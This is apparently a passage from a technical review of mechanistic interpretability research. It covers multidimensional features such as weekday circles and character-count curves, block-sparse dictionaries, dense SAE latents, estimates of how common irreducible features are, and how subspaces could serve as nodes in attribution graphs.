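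*Writers and readers.* Patching has traced information about the starting day from the MLPs at its own token, through attention heads, to the MLPs at the last token, but it did not isolate the part of that information carried by the plane. Identifying the components that read from the plane would require finding the heads or neurons that respond to its two directions, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the boundary heads for the character count.

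An interpretation of a subspace must specify whether it covers points between and beyond the known values. In Llama-3.1-8B, points between two days of the week do not seem to represent times of day. Engels and colleagues tested points only up to twice the radius of their fitted circle, so their map of answers does not cover longer vectors.

### Reading a block by norm and principal components

Fel and colleagues propose two readings for every block. The norm ‖z_g‖ can be used like the activation of an SAE latent. For the position within the block, they collect its contributions on all the tokens where it is active, compute their principal components, and use these as axes:

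u_g = V_gᵀ D_g z_g

The columns of V_g are the principal components. On images, each patch is coloured by its first three coordinates, shown as red, green and blue. In a photograph of a rabbit, one block covered the whole face, with different colours for the nose and the eyes. Two SAE latents on the same photograph simply marked the face and the ears.

Principal component analysis gives everyone who uses the same data the same axes (apart from their signs), but it does not give the axes meanings. It ranks directions by variance, which depends on the images or texts in the sample. If the days of the week form a regular heptagon and are equally common, the variance is the same in every direction of the plane, so the method does not single out one pair of axes. In a real sample, small differences in how often each day occurs would determine the axes.

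The formula as written also does not subtract the average contribution. If all the values of a feature share a large component, the first axis will mostly follow it and repeat what the norm already measures, much as the first component did for the weekday and month circles.

### An outside variable for the curve block

For the curve block in InceptionV1, the researchers had a better reference than variance, because they drew the curves themselves and knew the orientation θ of each one. They could therefore write the block's contribution as

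m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

Here m₀ is the average contribution, and a_ω and b_ω span the plane of the loop that goes round ω times. The loops for ω = 1, 2 and 3 hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

These planes have a meaning that the block's learned axes lack. The position in the ω = 1 plane gives the curve's full orientation. Turning the curve by 180° leaves its position in the ω = 2 plane unchanged, as does a turn of 120° in the ω = 3 plane. Olah and colleagues noticed in 2020 that some curve-detecting neurons respond equally to a curve and its 180° turn. Fel and colleagues think these neurons read the ω = 2 plane, which may explain the equal responses.

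The shares also determine which orientations the block treats as similar. If the loop in each plane is a perfect circle and we leave out the average, the cosine similarity of two contributions Δ apart is the sum of the shares times cos ωΔ, divided by the sum of the shares. With the first four waves, this gives the following values:

| Angle between two curves | Flat circle | Block | Original activations |
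|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| 90° | 0 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| 180° | −1 | −0.47 | −0.29 |

Someone who knew only that the block contains an "orientation circle" would expect curves 60° apart to be fairly similar, but they are almost unrelated. The block also gives the simple circle more weight, and the finer loops less, than the network does. In the network's response to the curves, the first four waves account for 44%, 26%, 17% and 7% of the variance.

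It is less clear that three is the right number of loops. In the block, the fourth wave still holds 7%, not far below the third. We would expect this gradual decline from a single curve that bends to keep different orientations apart, as the character-count curve does. The decomposition describes the shape well but does not show that later layers use each loop for a separate purpose.

### Reading a point by the inputs that share it

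InversionView (Huang, Panwar, Goyal and Hahn, 2024) interprets an activation through its preimage rather than through axes. The preimage is the set of inputs that produce nearly the same activation at the same place in the model. The activation therefore gives later components only the information that these inputs share.

Huang and Hahn used a version of this method to read NDM's subspaces in GPT-2 small, usually requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 within a subspace. Rotating the subspace's axes does not change this similarity, so the result does not depend on the basis. As they describe it, the original method trained a decoder to produce matching inputs. They instead searched stored activations from about 4,000 texts, half of which were prompts for the two circuits they were testing. Searching is simpler, but it can only return inputs already in the collection.

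The similarity threshold determines how finely a search distinguishes neighbouring values. At a threshold of 0.85, the search returns points within 32° of the starting point. On a flat weekday circle the days are 51° apart, so a search from Monday would return only Mondays. Months are 30° apart, so a search from January would also return December and February, and a reader might conclude that the point means "midwinter". If all the weekdays share a component twice as long as the circle's radius, the similarity between neighbouring days rises from 0.62 to 0.92, and the search from Monday would return Sundays and Tuesdays too.

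Cosine similarity ignores length, so the method would not distinguish a confident representation of Monday from an uncertain one if the two differed only in length. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that their method assumes that direction carries the meaning, which fails for codes like the onion representation in small recurrent networks.

An interpretation of a subspace should include the components that write to it, because a description of its contents may not distinguish it from other subspaces. Researchers found two subspaces in Qwen2.5-1.5B that both fit the label "stored knowledge", since both contain knowledge about the things a text mentions. In one, the knowledge always concerned the name or phrase at the current token. In the other, attention layers had brought it from elsewhere, so it could concern something mentioned earlier.

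### What an automatic score for blocks measures

Researchers often judge the latents of a dictionary with AutoInterp. A language model reads texts that activate a unit, writes an explanation, and uses it to predict which other texts activate the unit. Dalili and Mahdavi ran this test on 1,000 units from each of their GPT-2 dictionaries. SASA's blocks scored 83.2%, while the three kinds of SAE scored between 86.3% and 88.4%. Scores varied between repeated evaluations by at most about half a point, much less than this gap.

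The test used only the norm of each block's contribution, so it measured how well an explanation predicts *when* the block is active. A block that arranged the weekdays in calendar order would get the same score as one that arranged them randomly or gave all seven the same vector. The lower score is a real disadvantage for anyone who wants short descriptions of when units are active, but it is weak evidence about whether the structure inside a block is interpretable.

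Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block with several related values may be harder to cover with a single description. Alternatively, some blocks may contain more than one feature, and the two explanations are hard to separate. The description "names of weekdays" is short even though it covers seven values, while "names of weekdays, and also of months, years and seasons" is longer because the block is less unified.

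### One concept of time or four?

Group 1473, a six-dimensional block in the GPT-2 dictionary, fits this second description. It responds to days, months, years and seasons. When Dalili and Mahdavi plotted its values on such words in web text, the four categories occupied separate regions.

This is arguably one concept, since all four categories place something in time and some of their values are related. In Mistral 7B, for instance, the seasons lie on the circle of months. If GPT-2's block has the same arrangement, treating the seasons as a separate concept would lose their geometric relation to the months.

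Weekdays are harder to fit in, because no weekday belongs closer to March than to October. A dictionary might bundle them with months simply because one token rarely names both, so the two can share a block without interfering with each other, which leaves another block free for something else. In the Mistral dictionary, weekdays and months had different best blocks. Adding the month block's average vector raised the total probability of weekday names to at most 12.0%, far less than adding the weekday block's own vector did. This suggests that weekdays and months need not form a single unit, though it does not show how GPT-2 works.

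The block may also have too few dimensions to represent everything it responds to. Dalili and Mahdavi analyzed SAE reconstructions of temporal words at the same layer of GPT-2 small and found that covering 90% of the variance took ten principal components. The block has only six dimensions, so part of what distinguishes these words must lie outside it.

The block looks more like a bundle of features with a common signal for "a word about calendar time". If so, an interpretation should give the category and the position within it, without assigning a meaning to the space between Tuesday and March. Interventions could test whether we can change the weekday without affecting how the model handles months. If we can, and different neurons respond to the two regions, there is little reason to treat weekdays and months as one feature.

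### Could any cloud of points be given a story?

A sceptic could object that this kind of interpretation is too easy to produce. Principal components can be plotted for any data, and colouring an image by position within a block gives similar vectors similar colours by construction. People are good at finding themes in a few examples. With several blocks, several planes and a free choice of labels, some attractive pattern is bound to turn up.

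How much this matters depends on the number of values. Seven points can go round a loop in 360 different orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so calendar order in one given plane would be a fairly surprising coincidence. If we searched all ten planes formed by pairs of five principal components, the chance of finding it in at least one would be up to about 3%. Four seasons have only three possible orders, so finding them in sequence is very weak evidence. Twelve months have about 20 million, so the complete ring of months that Dalili and Mahdavi found inside a single Mistral block is very hard to attribute to chance.

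Choosing a view by hand makes the problem much worse. If seven points are in general position in a six-dimensional block, we can make them appear around an ellipse in any order by choosing which plane to project them onto. So calendar order is not evidence when the plane was chosen to show it. Principal components are safer because they are computed without the labels.

One reply to the sceptic is to compare the pattern with a null baseline, meaning data that lack the claimed structure but go through the same analysis. The curve block needed one because Fourier waves can describe any response, including noise. When Fel and colleagues replaced the finer loops with noise, the second and third waves each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance. This rules out noise as the source of the finer loops, but not other smooth curves, which would also have strong low-frequency waves. The baseline therefore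 supports the existence of the loops more than any particular interpretation of them.

Prediction on new data is a stricter test. In Dalili and Mahdavi's member-prediction test, accuracy on held-out examples rose from 86.2% with one block to 94.8% with up to four, so a single block does not hold everything the dictionary encodes about the member. But the classifier was trained on other examples of every member, and it would do equally well if the days were in the wrong order, as long as each had its own region. A test of the geometry would leave out a whole value, for example by fitting the circle to six days and predicting where the seventh falls. The number helix passed a test of this kind when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and used it for the others.

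The lighting block in DINOv3 is an intermediate case. The rendering software supplied the true brightness for comparison, which leaves little room for an invented interpretation. However, the researchers picked the block because it varied with the lighting on the same series of twelve objects, so a new set of objects would be a better test.

The third reply is to intervene, though different experiments support different causal claims. Fel and colleagues trained blocks on SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They prompted it for a pretzel, held the pretzel block at a chosen point for four generation steps, and got different kinds of pretzel at different points. For hats, men and coffee, they fitted a flexible grid to the points that occur in the block and generated an image at each grid position. Neighbouring positions gave similar images, but the grid's two axes had no separate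 meanings. We would expect this if position matters regardless of which axes are chosen. However, the results are example images judged by eye, and the claim that the images stay realistic rests partly on the assumption that the block has found the right subspace.

Interventions are most useful when an interpretation leads to a prediction that could fail. For example, a prediction based on the idea that the weekday circle represents continuous time failed when Gupta and colleagues moved activations halfway between days in Llama-3.1-8B.

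## How common are irreducible multidimensional features?

The weekday circle, the number helix and the character-count curve are a few cases from networks that may represent many thousands of features. To estimate how typical they are, we have to choose what to count, how to sample it and what threshold to set for irreducibility, and each choice can change the answer a lot.

Suppose a model has 1,000 one-dimensional features and a circle that represents the days of the week. In an SAE with one latent for each day, 7 of 1,007 latents (0.7%) belong to a multidimensional feature. In a dictionary with one block for the circle, it is 1 of 1,001 units (0.1%). The share also depends on the threshold for calling a feature irreducible, because reducibility in real activations is a matter of degree. How features are sampled matters too, because some are active far more often than others. Weekday names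 are rare, but nearly every token has a character count that gives its position in the line. A list of features would count the weekday and the character count equally, while a random sample of tokens would almost always include the character count and seldom the weekday.

### Three circles among 1,000 clusters

Engels and colleagues came closest to a systematic count in a language model when they searched GPT-2 small. They sorted roughly 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. Weekdays came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. They also looked at plots of about 500 clusters, and these three, which form circles, were the most interesting cases they found. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of some 2,700 clusters and found only the weekdays and the months.

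These results are compatible with very different estimates:

| Criterion | Clusters that meet it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised by eye, Mistral 7B | 2 of about 2,000 | 0.1% |
| Recognised by eye, GPT-2 | 3 of about 500 | 0.6% |
| Ranks at least as high as weekdays, GPT-2 | 9 of 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Ranks at least as high as months, GPT-2 | 28 of 1,000 | 2.8% |
| The same, with another way of combining the indices | 105 of 1,000 | 10.5% |

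The number of clusters is somewhat arbitrary. For GPT-2 the researchers fixed it in advance, and for Mistral it depended on the similarity threshold for linking latents. All the latents merged into one cluster when this threshold was low enough, each formed its own cluster when it was high enough, and the weekday cluster appeared only at thresholds in between.

Engels and colleagues offer four possible explanations for finding so few interpretable cases. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many such features.

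Their own ranking gives some support to the first explanation, because eight clusters scored higher than the weekdays and 25 of the top 28 were clusters other than the three circles. The highest-ranked clusters showed clear patterns when the researchers coloured the points by token, so they were not just noise. In two of them, the points also seemed to group by the next token. These clusters could be features nobody has described, or collections of separate features for different tokens that happen to score well.

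The second explanation is also plausible. The indices are averages over planes, so the test never captures the whole of a feature that needs six dimensions, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It can miss even a circle that lies in a single plane, because the average gives each plane that doesn't contain the circle as much weight as the one that does.

The researchers expect the clustering to improve greatly if it also uses the overlap between the inputs on which two latents fire. Grouping latents by firing patterns has since revealed other manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the first search missed some features, but a few more examples are not enough to estimate how common such features are.

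Newer methods that learn multidimensional units directly do not show how common irreducible multidimensional features are either. A mixture of factor analyzers assigns a subspace to every component, and a block-sparse dictionary assigns one to every block, so the number of these units would mostly reflect the methods' settings.

### Does a three-dimensional block contain a three-dimensional feature?

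A block can leave some of its dimensions unused, so one can at least measure how many it uses, as Fel and colleagues did for the vision model DINOv3. As they increased the block size to 16 directions, the average number of dimensions in use levelled off at about three. They conclude that concepts in DINOv3 are on average two- to four-dimensional. If each block held one irreducible feature, multidimensional features would be the norm in this model.

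Their measure is the stable rank. Put a block's values on many image patches into a matrix with one row per patch, and let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be its singular values, which measure how strongly the values extend along perpendicular directions. The standard definition is

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + … ) / s₁²

If all the values lie along one line, the stable rank is 1. If they extend equally in m directions, it is m. This says nothing about whether the directions belong together, as some simple cases show:

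| Contents of the block | Irreducible multidimensional feature? | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent features of equal variance, each averaging zero | No | 2 |
| An evenly filled circle | Yes | 2 |
| Seven equally common weekdays, each with its own perpendicular direction | No | 7 |
| An evenly filled circle plus a constant component twice its radius | Yes | 1.25 |

(The last value assumes that the calculation does not subtract the average first.)

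The stable rank can also be much lower than the number of dimensions a feature needs. In the curve block from InceptionV1, the largest loop accounts for 59% of the variance. If that loop is a perfect circle, the strongest direction accounts for half of that, or 29.5%, so the stable rank is 1/0.295, or about 3.4. However, the block's three main loops take up six dimensions.

More seriously, blocks may use several dimensions even when the features have only one. Using spare dimensions improves reconstruction, and one block can merge several separate linear features. In Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic data, blocks for one-dimensional features used several dimensions even with a penalty meant to shrink the blocks. An average of three dimensions in DINOv3 is therefore not enough to show that its features are multidimensional. Training the same blocks on data made only from single directions would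 help show how much of that average comes from the method.

The average also doesn't show how stable rank varies across blocks. If 80% of the blocks had a stable rank of 1 and the rest had 11, the mean would still be 3. The average is also hard to reconcile with another result from the same study, in which Group Lasso blocks used just under three of their 16 dimensions, while the other two designs used around ten or more. An average of three cannot hold for all the designs unless the two results count dimensions differently.

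Blocks often gave shorter descriptions of DINOv3's activations, and they also produced smoother maps of where concepts are active. With 64 active blocks, the maps varied about five times less between neighbouring image patches when blocks had four dimensions than when they had one. We would expect this if blocks keep the parts of one concept together, but merging separate features, such as one for a rabbit's nose and one for its eyes, would also make the maps smoother.

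### Latents that are almost always active

Some SAE latents are dense, meaning they are active on a large share of tokens, whereas a language model's features are usually pictured as representing rare events, such as the mention of a weekday. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

They first tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents of layer 25 from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original SAE. Removing the subspace spanned by an equally large set of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The model's activations therefore seem to contain a dense subspace that SAEs reliably pick up.

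Most dense latents came in pairs that pointed in almost opposite directions. For latents i and j, the researchers multiplied the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. The product is close to 1 if both pairs of directions are nearly opposite, since −1 × −1 = 1. Most latents active on over 30% of tokens had a partner for which this product was above 0.9. Latents cannot be negative, so an SAE uses such a pair to represent a single signed number.

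This could be evidence for one-dimensional features, but a plane that is active on most tokens would look the same. An SAE that represents a circle compactly needs two latents for each of two axes, which form two opposed pairs. Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may span the model's true dense representations without lining up with them, because the latents are active together so often that many other sets of axes would reconstruct the activations equally well. To find out whether two pairs form one feature, we would have to test whether their values depend on each other.

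Position in the text is a good candidate for an irreducible multidimensional feature. The researchers found dense latents that track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole input. They identified these latents by how steadily the projection rises or falls with that distance. Haiku's representation of the character count also rises steadily along one direction, but it forms a curve in six dimensions. The dense position latents could be the axes of similar curves.

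Other dense latents do not seem to have a fixed meaning. In the middle layers, some opposed pairs followed whichever topics a text was about. Steering along one pair moved the model's continuation towards the topic that a latent had marked earlier in the same text. For the most successful pairs, a language model found 2% to 5% of the continuations unclear when it judged them against examples from that text, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The researchers suggest that such a direction may work like a register that holds the current topic, though they cannot exclude a general meaning that is hard to describe. They explained fewer than half of the dense latents.

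The effect of dense latents on prevalence estimates depends on whether we count latents in the dictionary or active latents per token. Layer 25 has about 100 dense latents in a dictionary of thousands, so they hardly affect the first count. But each is active on over 10% of tokens, so on average more than ten are active per token. If many of them turned out to be axes of larger features, multidimensional features would be common in the activations despite being rare in the dictionary.

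### Varied effects of a single direction

Another approach is to study how latents affect the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed one latent at a time from the SAE's reconstruction in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, using up to 64 contexts per latent. They then checked whether the changes pointed in the same direction across contexts. If not, they tested for other patterns, such as two opposite directions or a low-dimensional subspace.

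One set of latents came from a task about which country a city is in. The results for those with at least eight usable contexts were:

| Kind of SAE | Latents | One direction | Low-dimensional or roughly so | Diffuse or undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 |

The few remaining latents had effects along two opposite directions or in several clusters. Only 25 of the 10,632 latents, or 0.2%, had one consistent effect. The 239 latents for copying, translating or applying a rule from the prompt were even less regular. Three had effects in one consistent direction, three had low-dimensional effects, and the rest had diffuse or undefined effects.

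It would be wrong to conclude that 99.8% of these latents belong to multidimensional features. Removing a latent with value z and direction d always changes the activation by −z d, which lies along a single line. If the change is small, the effect on the scores in context c is about

−z J_c d

where the matrix J_c contains the rates at which the scores change with the activation. This matrix depends on the rest of the prompt, because later attention layers and MLPs respond to everything else in the activations. The effect can therefore point in many directions although the feature is a single number. A latent that represents "copy the word that came next last time" should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

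Latents can also have consistent effects when they represent parts of a multidimensional feature. If the later layers were linear and worked the same way in every context, J_c would be constant and each latent would have one consistent effect, even if it were one of seven that together cover the weekday circle. Consistent effects are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to be one-dimensional.

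The low-dimensional effects are a little more suggestive. If several latents represent one curve and are active together, removing one leaves a different remainder at each point of the curve, and later layers may respond differently to each. But ordinary differences between prompts could produce the same pattern. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent for France might make the model favour another country in one sentence and another language in a different one. They also caution that their results apply to one model, one layer and latents chosen for particular tasks. The study gives good reason to doubt that a latent has one fixed effect, but it provides hardly any information about how many features are irreducible.

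### Why the known cases are cycles and numbers

Nearly all the well-studied examples in language models are cyclic or numerical. Researchers already knew the order of the weekdays and of the numbers, so they could colour the points in a plot by weekday or number and see whether they fell in order. A curve for kinds of apology would be much harder to recognise, because there is no agreed order to compare it with. Even when an order exists, someone has to think to look for it, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count.

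This selection makes the known cases a poor sample in two ways. Features without an obvious order may be multidimensional and go unnoticed. Also, curves turn up repeatedly among ordered concepts, but we can't apply that success rate to features such as "text in French" or "mention of a court case", which may well need only one direction.

Images make the search easier. Fel and colleagues generated images that matched successive points in one DINOv3 block, and the images changed smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. Other blocks covered fur, foliage and bedding. None of these has an obvious order to test for in advance. However, the examples were selected for a gallery, and a smooth change from cabbage to cauliflower could also lie along a single direction.

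There are also reasons to expect real differences between vision and language. Lighting, viewing angle and orientation vary continuously in photographs, and the researchers suggest that DINOv3's average of three dimensions may reflect the spatial nature of its tasks. Text consists of discrete tokens, and even the weekday circle seems to be mostly seven separate points. The rate of multidimensional features in a vision model is therefore weak evidence about the rate in language models, especially since the researchers doubt that their blocks suit language.

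### The case for "rare" and the case for "common"

The best argument that irreducible features are rare in language models is that people have looked at thousands of clusters and recognised very few such features. Michaud and colleagues' search for nearly parallel latents in Gemma 2 2B also makes it unlikely that a large share of the dictionary's latents finely tile a few manifolds.

Engels and colleagues add a theoretical consideration. They prove that a space with d dimensions has room for at least

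(1/m) exp(C d δ² / m²)

almost perpendicular subspaces of m dimensions, where δ is the permitted overlap and C is a constant. Going from directions to planes divides the exponent by four. If the true capacity fell this quickly, networks would have a strong incentive to give each feature as few dimensions as possible. However, their upper bound is far higher, and the lower one comes from bundling directions that are already almost perpendicular. Random planes do better. For a fixed overlap and a large d, a standard counting argument gives nearly the same exponent for planes as for directions. Lack of room is thus not a convincing reason for multidimensional features to be rare.

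Irreducible multidimensional features may be common, because the searches for them could have missed many. The searches relied on clusters that an SAE may not produce, on tests in two dimensions and on patterns that a person can recognise, so the 0.1% to 0.6% recognised by eye is a poor guide to how many they missed. Word statistics should also produce such features. They are enough on their own to arrange the months in a circle, and the same reasoning applies to the many concepts whose neighbouring values occur in similar contexts, including sizes, ages, prices, dates and degrees of certainty. This argument supports curved arrangements more strongly than it supports irreducible features that the model uses, since a network can copy a pattern from the text without computing with it.

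On current evidence, the claim that irreducible multidimensional features are rare seems stronger if we count entries in a dictionary, where most features are probably specific and seldom active. The claim is much weaker if we count the features active on a typical token, because position, numerical size and other ordered quantities may be present most of the time.

All of this evidence comes from fairly small or old models. The broad searches covered GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the studies of dense latents and of effects mainly used Gemma 2 2B, and the most detailed case from a commercial model is Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024. Irreducible features could be more or less common in the largest current models. A wider residual stream has more room for mutually exclusive values to lie at right angles, which would make more features reducible. But a more capable model may also represent more quantities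 that vary by degree, and may use extra dimensions to separate neighbouring values.

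## How can subspaces be used in attribution graphs?

An attribution graph describes how a model produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributes to the next. Current graphs use single latents as nodes, so a circle representing weekdays or a curve representing character counts appears as several nodes with separate edges. Making the whole subspace one node would reduce the number of nodes, but a single number would no longer be enough to describe each of its edges.

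### How circuit tracing builds a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method that several later papers build on. Its main obstacle is the MLP layers. They are non-linear, so there is no simple way to say how much of their output comes from each feature in their input. The researchers therefore replace the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding an activation from itself:

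aᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ·x), MLP(x) ≈ Σ aᵢ dᵢ

Latent i reads the input x along its encoder direction eᵢ and writes to the output along its decoder direction dᵢ. JumpReLU replaces values below a learned threshold with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a cross-layer version, in which a latent reads from one layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. When they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with 10 million such latents, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half the test prompts.

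To study a particular prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back as extra nodes, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which are the weights each head gives to earlier tokens, and the factors that normalise the activations. Everything between one latent's output and another's input is then linear, and the edge from source s to target t is

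A = a_s w, with w = e_t · J d_s

The matrix J maps a vector at the source's layer and token to one at the target's, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. A cross-layer latent has one such term for each layer it writes to. If a latent for "Monday" has an activation of 3 and its weight to a later latent is 0.5, the edge between them is 1.5. The edges into a latent add up to its value before the threshold is applied.

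The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Many of the remaining nodes are near duplicates. In a graph for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three latents respond to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for this task. The researchers merged such nodes into supernodes by hand because no automated method they tried covered all the groupings they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group nodes, though its pipeline does not use information about how attribution flows between them.

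A supernode differs from a subspace because its latents share a role on one prompt, and a different set of latents may fill the same role on another. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. A block keeps the same directions on every prompt and also records where in the subspace the activation lies.

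### When an edge becomes a matrix

One could build a transcoder from blocks instead of single latents, but nobody seems to have published one as of October 2026. Graphs for vision-language models (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) and image generators (*DifFRACT*, 2026) also use single latents, although blocks have so far had their best results on images. We can still work out what the edges in a graph built from blocks would look like.

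Let the source block contain r numbers z_s and write to the residual stream through its decoder matrix D_s. Let the target block read through its encoder matrix W_t. The source then contributes the vector

M z_s, with M = W_t J D_s

M is an r × r matrix. Ignoring constant offsets, the target's value z_t is the sum of the vectors from all its sources.

The individual entries of M mean little, because we can rotate the axes inside each block. If Q_s and Q_t are the two rotations, M becomes Q_t M Q_sᵀ, which describes the same connection with different numbers. The singular values, which measure how much the edge stretches or shrinks perpendicular directions, do not change. For two planes, singular values of 1 and 1 mean that the edge transmits a circle undistorted, while 1 and 0 mean that it flattens the circle onto a line, so the target receives only one coordinate. (This assumes that the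 directions in each block are perpendicular and of length one. Otherwise the singular values partly reflect the choice of units.)

Singular values leave out the angle of rotation, though. A rotation that moves every weekday forward by one day and a rotation that moves it forward by two both have singular values of 1 and 1. The angle between a point in one block and its image in another has no meaning of its own, because it depends on the axes we choose for each block. But if two edges M₁ and M₂ connect the same two blocks on different prompts, M₂M₁⁻¹ rotates the target plane by the same angle whatever axes we choose, apart from the sign if we allow reflections. To interpret a single edge, we need labelled points, such as where Monday lies in the source and Wednesday in the target.

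Pruning also requires a single number per edge. The length of M z_s would work, since it does not depend on the axes. Another option is the component of M z_s along the target's final value, because these components add up to the target's norm, just as ordinary edges add up to a latent's input. But this second measure can miss a source that determines the target's position, such as the one that makes a weekday Wednesday rather than another day. Suppose two sources contribute (2, −1) and (0, 1), which add up to (2, 0). The second contributes nothing along (2, 0), but removing it would rotate the target by 27°.

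*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) suggests a way to recover such sources. It keeps the usual graph but traces back from a linear probe's score for a concept instead of a token's score. For a circle, we could trace back from the Wednesday score minus the Thursday score. This difference is a single number, but it depends on the position on the circle.

Interventions would also have to change. Ameisen and colleagues usually test an edge by setting latents to the negative of their normal values and checking whether later latents respond as the graph predicts. In a weekday block, this would move Monday to the opposite side of the circle, between Thursday and Friday, rather than suppress it. To remove the day, we would set the block to zero. To test the edge's geometry, we would rotate the source block by one day and check that the target block also rotates by one day. The model's responses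 may not match such precise predictions. Even for single latents, an intervention's effects in the replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 one layer later, and the differences grew in later layers.

### Two days later

To illustrate how the two kinds of graph would describe the same step, suppose a model answers "Two days from Monday is" by rotating the weekday circle. Llama 3.1 8B does not seem to answer calendar questions this way.

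With one latent per day in the source and one per day in the target, there are 49 possible edges. If the latents' directions are evenly spaced around the circle, none of the 49 weights is zero. The weight from Monday is 1 to Wednesday, 0.62 to Tuesday and Thursday, −0.22 to Monday and Friday, and −0.90 to Saturday and Sunday. With a subspace for each circle, a single rotation by 103° replaces all of them:

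M = [ −0.22 −0.97 ; 0.97 −0.22 ]

(The semicolon separates the two rows.)

Only Monday is active in the source for a single prompt, so the graph would have fewer than 49 edges. If the target latents' thresholds are above 0.62, only Wednesday passes, and the graph has one edge. The rotation is simpler than the latents when we compare prompts. The latents give seven different graphs, one from Monday to Wednesday, another from Tuesday to Thursday and so on, and someone has to notice the pattern, whereas the rotation covers all seven starting days.

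The table of 49 weights has only two non-zero singular values, both 3.5, because every weight comes from the same map between two planes. We could also look for this pattern in an ordinary transcoder. If the weights from one group of latents to another had this form, the pair would be a good candidate for a subspace edge.

However, this rotation is correct only for two days. For three days it has to be 154°, and the number of days is also an input to the question. With frozen attention, edges add their contributions, so changing Monday to Tuesday changes the target by the same vector whatever the duration. But the answer has to move from Wednesday to Thursday when the duration is two, and from Thursday to Friday when it is three. On a circle, the second change is a vector turned by 51° from the first, so the sum of one linear edge from the day and one from the duration cannot produce both.

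Ameisen and colleagues describe the same problem for single latents as a "parallelogram constraint". Suppose a latent for the answer "Wednesday" receives a contribution from the starting day and another from the duration. Its inputs then satisfy

h(Monday, 2) + h(Tuesday, 1) = h(Monday, 1) + h(Tuesday, 2)

If the latent's threshold is zero and it is active for both combinations on the left, at least one term on the right must also be positive, even though the correct answers there are Tuesday and Thursday. The model therefore needs an intermediate step. In the graphs for addition, this step appears as latents for particular pairs of digits. For weekdays, it could take up to 49 latents, one for each pair of starting day and duration.

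An edge with two sources could describe the interaction more compactly. If the day and the duration each lie on their own circle, the edge could multiply their coordinates as the clock algorithm does, and an array of eight coefficients, four of them zero, would cover all 49 pairs of day and duration. But a block transcoder modelled on the block-sparse featurizer would not learn such an edge, because its encoder and decoder are linear, so an active block always applies the same matrix to its input. It could probably at best reduce the table from 49 entries to seven, using one block per duration, each with its own rotation, and it would have to learn to select the right block.

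### Two accounts of a line break

Attention heads multiply two inputs, but freezing the attention patterns removes this multiplication from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a latent on the tokens after "(B)", but it does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step determines the attention patterns, which are frozen.

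The same gap would hide the central step of line breaking, in which a head compares the character count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues therefore supplemented their graph with attributions for the attention scores. A head's score for a pair of tokens has the form

x_qᵀ B x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the activations at the current and earlier tokens, and B combines the head's query and key weights. If we write both activations as sums of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents. With blocks, each pair of blocks contributes z_qᵀ(D_qᵀ B D_k)z_k, where the small matrix in parentheses describes how the head compares the two subspaces. The number of pairs grows with the product of the number of units at each token, which is a practical reason to prefer fewer, larger units.

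The line-breaking study describes this comparison of character count with line width in terms of both latents and geometry. In the graph for the "aluminum" prompt, the most influential node is a late latent that is active when the next word would overrun the line. Its two strongest inputs are a latent that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line. The attention attributions trace the end-of-line latent to one latent for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and another for a current count of 35 to 50. In the geometric account, the head rotates the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which gives a rule for every width rather than a list of the ranges that match on this prompt.

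Gurnee and colleagues regard both descriptions as true, apart from reconstruction errors, but they say the latents impose a "complexity tax" by splitting one computation into many small interactions. A block would remove only part of this complexity. If each curve had ten latents, there would be 100 pairs, whereas a map between two six-dimensional subspaces has 36 entries. Most of the simplification comes from knowing the curve's parameter. If the six dimensions held three waves of known frequency, a single number, the shift in characters, would determine the whole matrix.

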